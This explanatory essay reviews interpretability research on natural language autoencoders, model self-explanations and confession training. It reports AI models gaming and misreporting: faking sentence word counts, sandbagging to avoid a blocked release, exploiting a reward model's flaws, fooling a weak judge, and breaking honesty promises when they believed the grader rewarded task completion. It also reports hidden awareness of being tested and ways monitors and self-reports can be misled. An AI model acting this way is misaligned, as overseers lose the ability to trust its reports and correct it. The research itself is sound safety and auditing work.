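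1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation h at one token and one layer, scaled to a length of 1.
2. The first copy, the activation verbalizer (AV), receives h in place of one token's vector in a fixed prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the activation reconstructor (AR), reads only the description and produces an estimate of h. This copy has no layers beyond the one that h came from.
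4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimate closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close estimate.

Both copies therefore work to reduce the same quantity:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, here the distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs words, which training can't adjust by small amounts as it can numbers. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the more successful ones more likely.

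The researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the autoencoder's loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached values between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require readable English, and some early runs produced increasingly garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these lists, which already gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and later penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of the lists. The descriptions therefore begin as one Claude model's guesses about another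 model's processing, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

### What the descriptions get right and wrong

The descriptions became more informative during training, as measured by five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, for example, the score on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably also do well on these tests, so they are more useful for comparing autoencoders than for showing that an autoencoder is needed.

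The verbalizer's descriptions might have contained a code that only the reconstructor could use. To check, the researchers paraphrased them, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also edited a description to test its effect on Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit and carrots. They changed these to a mouse and cheese, reconstructed activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit contained the word "mouse", so it might have promoted that word directly.

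A second edit avoided this problem. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the instructions showed a reward for even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to Claude's activations, it gave odd numbers much more often. They interpret the description as capturing Claude's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) proposes a weaker reading, that the added vector acts like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief.

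The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text, and their share stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and use other methods to check what they find.

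### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to investigate Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one such case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before Claude wrote any Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. The evidence came from the data itself, where they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

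Anthropic's researchers also looked for signs that Claude recognised tests without mentioning it. In one scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It did not, and it wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that descriptions showed such awareness in 16% of trials in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in real conversations.

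These percentages depend on the counting method. The researchers described 50 random tokens from each response and counted the whole transcript if any one description referred to a test. If each description had a 0.1% chance of doing so by mistake, independently of the others, the share of transcripts wrongly counted would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

If the chance were 0.5% per description, it would be 22%. The low rate in real conversations is therefore an essential control, because it shows that the verbalizer does not produce such remarks about everything. In another control, transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, the rate was 4% (2 of 50), and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in writing.

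Two experiments varied how much an interaction should seem like a test to Claude. Adding a vector for "I am being tested" to Claude's activations raised its measured awareness of being tested, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations tried. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only registered artificial wording or a benchmark's format would change in the same way. The experiments support the conclusion that something in Claude distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but the claim that Claude believed it was being tested rests on the verbalizer's wording.

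Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on asking Claude directly whether the conversation was a test, though asking would be much simpler. Claude might work out the answer only when asked, by rereading the whole conversation, and a deceptive model might lie. The verbalizer sees a single activation, so it has less to infer the answer from, and its training rewards reconstructing that activation, regardless of what the original model would disclose.

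### Finding a hidden motive

The auditing benchmark uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. All of them serve one hidden motive, to please the system that scored its answers during training. The model had learned that system's supposed preferences from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws. Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of investigations, and agents with other tools succeeded in less than 3%.

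That is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of investigations, and the autoencoder didn't significantly raise the number of individual habits they found. The introspection adapter, by contrast, revealed habits but not the goal behind them. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring system's flaws, while one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits. When agents could search only the data from the model's initial training, they found the invented documents quickly and the autoencoder gave them no advantage. Agents that could search all the training data mostly looked in the later stages instead, and the autoencoder did help them.

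### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Suppose a verbalizer receives activations from texts about tea, coffee and juice, and describes them as "France", "Spain" and "Italy". If the reconstructor learns which country goes with which drink, it can rebuild every activation perfectly from false descriptions. Paraphrasing might not expose the problem, because the reconstructor might map "the French Republic" to the same activation as "France". Starting from sensible descriptions makes such a complete swap unlikely, but the loss does not penalize it. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does.

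*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of this gap from a similar method that Chalnev developed independently. The method's descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than his verbalizer did.

A more realistic danger is that a description is partly false, because four true claims may be enough for a good reconstruction even if a fifth is false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, deleting a true one damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking claims one by one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately on whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

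Optimising reconstruction for longer can even make descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several versions of the autoencoder for the small model Qwen3-8B over 500 rounds of training. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced this information with details that helped more with reconstruction. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones made the descriptions more accurate when done for the last 50 rounds, but vague when done throughout training.

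Even an accurate description of an activation may not explain the behaviour that followed. In the study of unexpected answers that included the misread random-number code, Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve the agent's predictions. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. For the acid-reflux patient, such a tool might report that the user had suggested reflux without showing whether the suggestion changed the diagnosis.

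### The text, the model or the verbalizer?

A verbalizer can also give a correct answer that it did not get from the model's processing. It may reconstruct the original text from the activations, which anyone could have read, and fill in the rest from its own knowledge. Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025), using Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained by the LatentQA method. They count information as privileged if it can be obtained from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

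One study began with tests from earlier research, such as naming a country's currency from the activations for a text that mentions the country. As a control, the researchers gave the same language model the text and the question but no activations.

| Average accuracy over six kinds of fact | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA verbalizer | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
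| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

Neither method did better than reading the text, so success on these tests does not show that a verbalizer reveals privileged information. A second control used a separate model, trained on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the activations it produced. An ordinary language model then answered the questions using the reconstructed text. When the reconstruction used the activations from every token, the answers were about as accurate as the LatentQA verbalizer's on most of the tests. The verbalizer could therefore also have succeeded by recovering the text, though this does not prove that it did.

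Their strongest test used knowledge that only the model under study had. They fine-tuned it on biographies of invented people, then gave it new text about those people and asked a verbalizer without this training about their tastes and origins. In one version the facts fitted common associations with the people's names, in another they shuffled the facts, and in a third they invented the facts as well. These are the LatentQA verbalizer's results for Llama:

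| Facts about the people | Country | Favourite music | Favourite board game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 72% | 33% | 42% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizer did well only when it could guess the answer from the name. Even when it read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones.

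They also reversed the arrangement, training the verbalizer on the invented world but not the model it was reading. A verbalizer that reported only what was in the activations should have found nothing about that world, yet this one gave answers that were correct in the invented world in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these would have been lucky guesses, but none could have come from knowledge in the other model.

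These results are less damaging if the activations barely contained the facts. Karvonen and colleagues note that in a related set of biographies, even probes trained on the activations reached only 25%. When they repeated the shuffled test with their activation oracles, accuracy on three open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So broader training lets a verbalizer recover some facts that neither the text nor its own knowledge supplies, though the verbalizer still misses most of them.

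The secret-word tests are better evidence that a verbalizer can read something new, because the word is absent from the prompt and the oracle's training never included that fine-tuned model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with a different kind of verbalizer. They gave it the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

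Anthropic's auditing benchmark is weaker evidence against the objection. The researchers made the verbalizer from the altered Haiku itself, so its weights already held some knowledge of the fictional Oxford study. When a description mentions the study, the information could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate these two sources. If it still mentioned the study as often, the activations would not be the source.

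Bazzani and Mossing's tests include the comparison with reading the text that Millicent Li and colleagues wanted. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 wordings of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The autoencoder had therefore extracted information that Qwen's activations contained but Qwen could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, read only the text and was much more accurate than Qwen was with either method.

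## When a self-explanation adds to outside tools

An investigator who can already run probes and patch activations can also ask the model why it gave an answer. Asking takes almost no effort, but the reply is useful only if it contains something the tools missed or would have taken much longer to find.

### Sarkar's objection and Li's hope

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own answer is not an explanation. When a user asks for reasons, the model runs again and predicts new text one token at a time. An explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, weights or activations behind the answer. If the model can't draw on these while it writes, its text can't reflect them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to describe.

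Sarkar illustrates the harm with a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had cited was real. ChatGPT replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases, but the case did not exist. The example shows the danger of relying on a model to confirm its own claims, although the lawyer asked about a court case and not about the model's workings.

Sarkar's argument depends on its "if" clause. A model can't read its weights, but attention gives it access to activations from the positions where it wrote its answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model reporting on its answer can therefore use reasoning it never wrote down, though they have not measured how much this helps. So Sarkar's argument doesn't prove its conclusion, but it is still a fair warning about untrained models, whose explanations often leave out the real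 cause. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument more cautiously in *From Plausible to Actionable*, calling real introspection unlikely.

Sarkar sees a use for the explanations chatbots give for their answers. Arguments for and against an answer can help a user judge it, provided the chatbot first states that it can't explain its own behaviour. Someone checking a spreadsheet formula needs an explanation of the formula more than an explanation of the network.

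Belinda Li is much more hopeful. She notes that ChatGPT's main technologies existed years before a simple chat window made them popular, and thinks interpretability could spread the same way. A model trained on several kinds of question about itself might combine those skills to answer a new kind. Training could also change a model's behaviour to match its explanations. A user could then tell a model to stop considering a patient's gender, and the model would change its procedure.

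Part of her case is true by definition, because she calls a model introspective only if it explains itself better than an outsider with equal resources could. Whether models do this has to be tested, and the evidence is divided. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour, using data about either their own behaviour or each other's. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own.

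### What the investigator might gain

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, and patching tests only the replacement a researcher chose. A model's answer can name a cause that nobody had listed, which Africa considers one of the main attractions of explanations in ordinary language. A wrong suggestion does little harm if researchers then test it. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, descriptions of activations suggested that training data was faulty, and the evidence came from the data itself.

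But other sources of hypotheses may be just as good. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a behaviour. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Researchers should also compare a model's own account with guesses made this way.

Asking a model about itself also scales well. An investigator can ask a model one question after each of 100,000 conversations, then use slower tools on the few hundred with unusual replies. Barez and colleagues recommend self-reports for this kind of triage.

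Users can also ask a model follow-up questions about its explanation. A doctor can ask whether the suggestion of reflux mattered and what would have changed the diagnosis, while getting more detail from a probe usually means training a new one. Each reply needs its own check, because a model can give a false first answer and then keep its later answers consistent with it.

Finally, most people can't see inside commercial models. They can ask a model about itself, but its self-reports don't replace access to the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) explains that an auditor who can only query a model can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it. Understanding the computation can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. A model's assurance can't provide that evidence, and Barez and colleagues reject self-reports as the only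 evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

### Audits with true and false explanations

The most direct comparison is in *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules. Each case had ten fields, including colour and horsepower, and each rule used one to four of them. A third of the models also learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false rule based on other fields, and the rest had no training in explanation.

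Each AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted the rest. Some investigators also received the output of one tool. Others received the model's stated reasons, which the researchers obtained by starting its reply with the decision and the word "because". The table shows the investigators' accuracy.

| Extra information | True explanations | False explanations | No explanation training |
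|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 75.5% | 74.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each field contributed to a decision, was the best tool. True explanations did slightly better than this tool, and false ones did slightly worse than no extra information. This second difference is within the margin of error, but the false explanations did mislead investigators, who named the wrong fields more often than expected by chance. The ten real decisions probably limited this effect by contradicting the false rule.

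An investigator doesn't know in advance which column applies. If a share p of models explain themselves truly and the rest falsely, the averages in the table give

accuracy from asking = 73.1 + 8.7p

accuracy from relevance patching = 78.7 + 0.7p

The two are equal when p is 0.7, so on this benchmark asking the models beats the best tool only if more than 70% of them give true explanations.

The main comparison doesn't show what asking adds to a tool, because each investigator received only one kind of extra information. Zhong and colleagues do prove a limit on how much a tool can add to an explanation, and the proof also works with the roles reversed:

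gain in best possible accuracy from asking ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information that the explanation gives about the model's decision to someone who already has everything else, including the tool's output. It is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If I is 0.02, asking the model for an explanation can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the tool has already revealed the whole rule, I is zero and even a perfect explanation adds nothing.

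These models had learned to recite a planted rule, so the study shows how useful a true or false explanation is to an investigator, but not how often ordinary models give true ones.

### How much should one answer count?

Suppose a model detects an unusual internal state as often as Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts at Lindsey's best setting, with 20% hits and no false alarms in 100 sham trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Suppose also that other evidence leads an investigator to expect the state in 10% of conversations. At the 3% rate, 1,000 conversations would give these results on average:

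| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State present | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| State absent | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 47 | 953 | 1,000 |

A "yes" raises the probability of the state from 10% to 20 / 47, or about 43%. A "no" lowers it only to 80 / 953, or about 8%, because the model misses most cases.

The first figure depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.5% instead of 3%, a "yes" would raise the probability to about 82%. The hit rate is uncertain too. If it were 11%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the false-alarm rate were still 3%, a "yes" would raise the probability to only 29%.

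Even so, such a model would help an investigator choose cases to examine. The 47 conversations with a "yes" contain 20 real cases, while 47 chosen at random would contain about five. The investigator would still miss the other 80 real cases.

If a probe has already examined the conversations, the investigator should start from the probability supported by the probe's reading. The hit and false-alarm rates for the model's answers should come from conversations with similar readings. Otherwise the calculation may count the same evidence twice. Asking the model can add nothing, as in Ferrara's experiments, where probes detected alterations that the models' answers did not reveal.

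Rates measured on injected states may not hold for natural ones. Lindsey chose the layer and strength that worked best and told the model to expect injections. An injected vector also doesn't belong to the conversation, so a mechanism that reacts to anything out of place may catch it and miss a natural state. The false alarm rate could also change, since a conversation about bread gives the model an ordinary reason to mention bread.

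Karvonen and colleagues suggest a similar reason why tools that read activations helped to find quirks that researchers had planted by fine-tuning, but did not help with natural behaviour. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is usually part of the conversation. An investigator in the diagnosis case should therefore measure the rates on real diagnoses, with and without a user's suggestion.

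### Questions that invite a misleading answer

A model's report about itself is less trustworthy when it describes an algorithm rather than a state. A model may need to read only one piece of information from its activations to report that a suggestion is active. But a procedure such as Claude's method of addition is spread over several layers, and no single state necessarily represents all of it.

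Anyone could guess some self-explanations from the text. A model will probably cite the patient's burning pain whether or not the pain determined its diagnosis, so that answer is no evidence that the model has access to its own state. Cases where the obvious explanation is wrong are much more informative.

The third danger is that the model benefits from giving a particular answer. Barez and colleagues warn that a model trained to please users may give the explanation it predicts they will like, and that a misaligned model might hide its objectives. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations usually help observers predict a model's behavior, but they leave open whether this holds when the model has a reason to mislead them.

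### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward a model for reporting honestly on its own behavior. A version of GPT-5 Thinking was trained to write a second output, called a "confession", after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission can't lower the reward for the main answer. The model can therefore cheat, keep that reward and earn another by admitting it.

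In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. It admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. This figure depends partly on how often the model broke its instructions. If it did so in 20% of trials, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those trials.

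A further experiment used a weak judge to score both the model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every breach. Barak and colleagues think this happened because a true confession is easier to write and verify than a good lie. If a denial fools the judge half the time, confessing earns a higher average reward as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time.

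By the same arithmetic, a model can sometimes do better by staying silent. Suppose a breach is so subtle that the judge would notice it in only 1% of cases, but would misunderstand a true account of it in 5%. The model would then earn the reward 99% of the time by staying silent and 95% of the time by confessing. The method should therefore work best for obvious cheating.

Confessions are also better at revealing what a model did than why. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but did not admit doing so to avoid a score that would block its release. Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to an outside monitor that was trying to detect the influence of hints and biases. In many cases, this monitor did worse than one that read the model's chain-of-thought.

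A larger risk is that the model learns to please the judge rather than to be honest. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they believe their grader, the automated system that scores them, rewards. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For another copy, they reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

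| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing tasks | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This is partly encouraging for confession training, because the late version was mostly honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. But its honesty depended on that belief, so a model like this might confess reliably during training and stop when it concludes that nobody is scoring its confessions, or that the judge rewards reports of no wrongdoing.

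Højmark and colleagues did not test confessions, and safety training might change the result. They also show why asking a model about its loyalties isn't enough to determine them. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. An investigator who saw only the choice would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's loyalties. A better test would adapt their method by teaching one copy of a model that the judge rewards admissions and another that the judge rewards reports of no breaches. If the two copies then confessed to the same breaches at different rates, their confessions would depend on the reward they expected.

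### Checks, from cheap to expensive

**The investigator should ask the question several times and in different words.** Each attempt should start from the same point in the conversation so that the model can't see its earlier replies. Asking both "Did the suggestion affect your diagnosis?" and "Was your diagnosis independent of the suggestion?" exposes a model that answers "yes" regardless of the question. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that identical prompts can produce different explanations, and that even removing a comma can change an answer.

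An explanation that keeps changing deserves little trust, but a model can also give the same false explanation every time. In the example above, a second "yes" would raise the probability from 43% to about 83% if the errors in the two answers were independent. Answers from the same model usually share some errors, so the real increase would be smaller.

One way to test a model's self-report is to compare it with the explanation given by a text-only observer, another model that reads the same conversation. If the two explanations match, the report is not evidence of inside knowledge, though it may still be true. A capable observer is hard to beat. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how prompt changes would affect them, the models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. Models trained to explain their behaviour in their own words helped weak observers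 predict it but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A test that takes more resources is most likely to be worthwhile where the report and the observer disagree.

Adding sham trials helps estimate a model's false-alarm rate. For a natural influence, these are similar conversations without it. If a model raises no false alarms in n trials, its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3 / n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a false alarm. With a rate below 1%, a "yes" in the earlier example would raise the probability to at least 69%.

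An investigator can test a self-explanation by changing the named cause and checking whether the behaviour changes. If the named cause is the user's suggestion, the investigator removes the suggestion and runs the model again, preferably many times. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses to each version of a prompt in their evaluations. They counted a change as having an effect if it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 or less. Such wide margins are sensible because two sets of 30 responses can differ by about 25 points by chance.

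A control edit makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose the model diagnoses reflux in 27 of 30 runs with the suggestion, in 6 of 30 without it, and in 26 of 30 when the investigator removes an unrelated sentence instead. The suggestion clearly mattered, because removing it changed the diagnosis far more often than the control edit did. If removing the suggestion had not changed the diagnosis, the conclusion would be weaker, since the symptoms alone might have been enough to produce the same diagnosis. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that removing text can also change the answer by making the prompt unnatural. An investigator with access to the activations can avoid this problem by patching the state that the model named instead of editing the text.

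After this last check, the investigator no longer needs to trust the report, which has served its purpose by suggesting what to change. Cases are harder when nobody can cleanly remove the suspected cause, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that a conversation is a test. Karvonen and colleagues point out that explanations would be most valuable in these cases, because no other method can check the answer. An investigator can then judge the model only by its record on similar questions whose answers can be checked.
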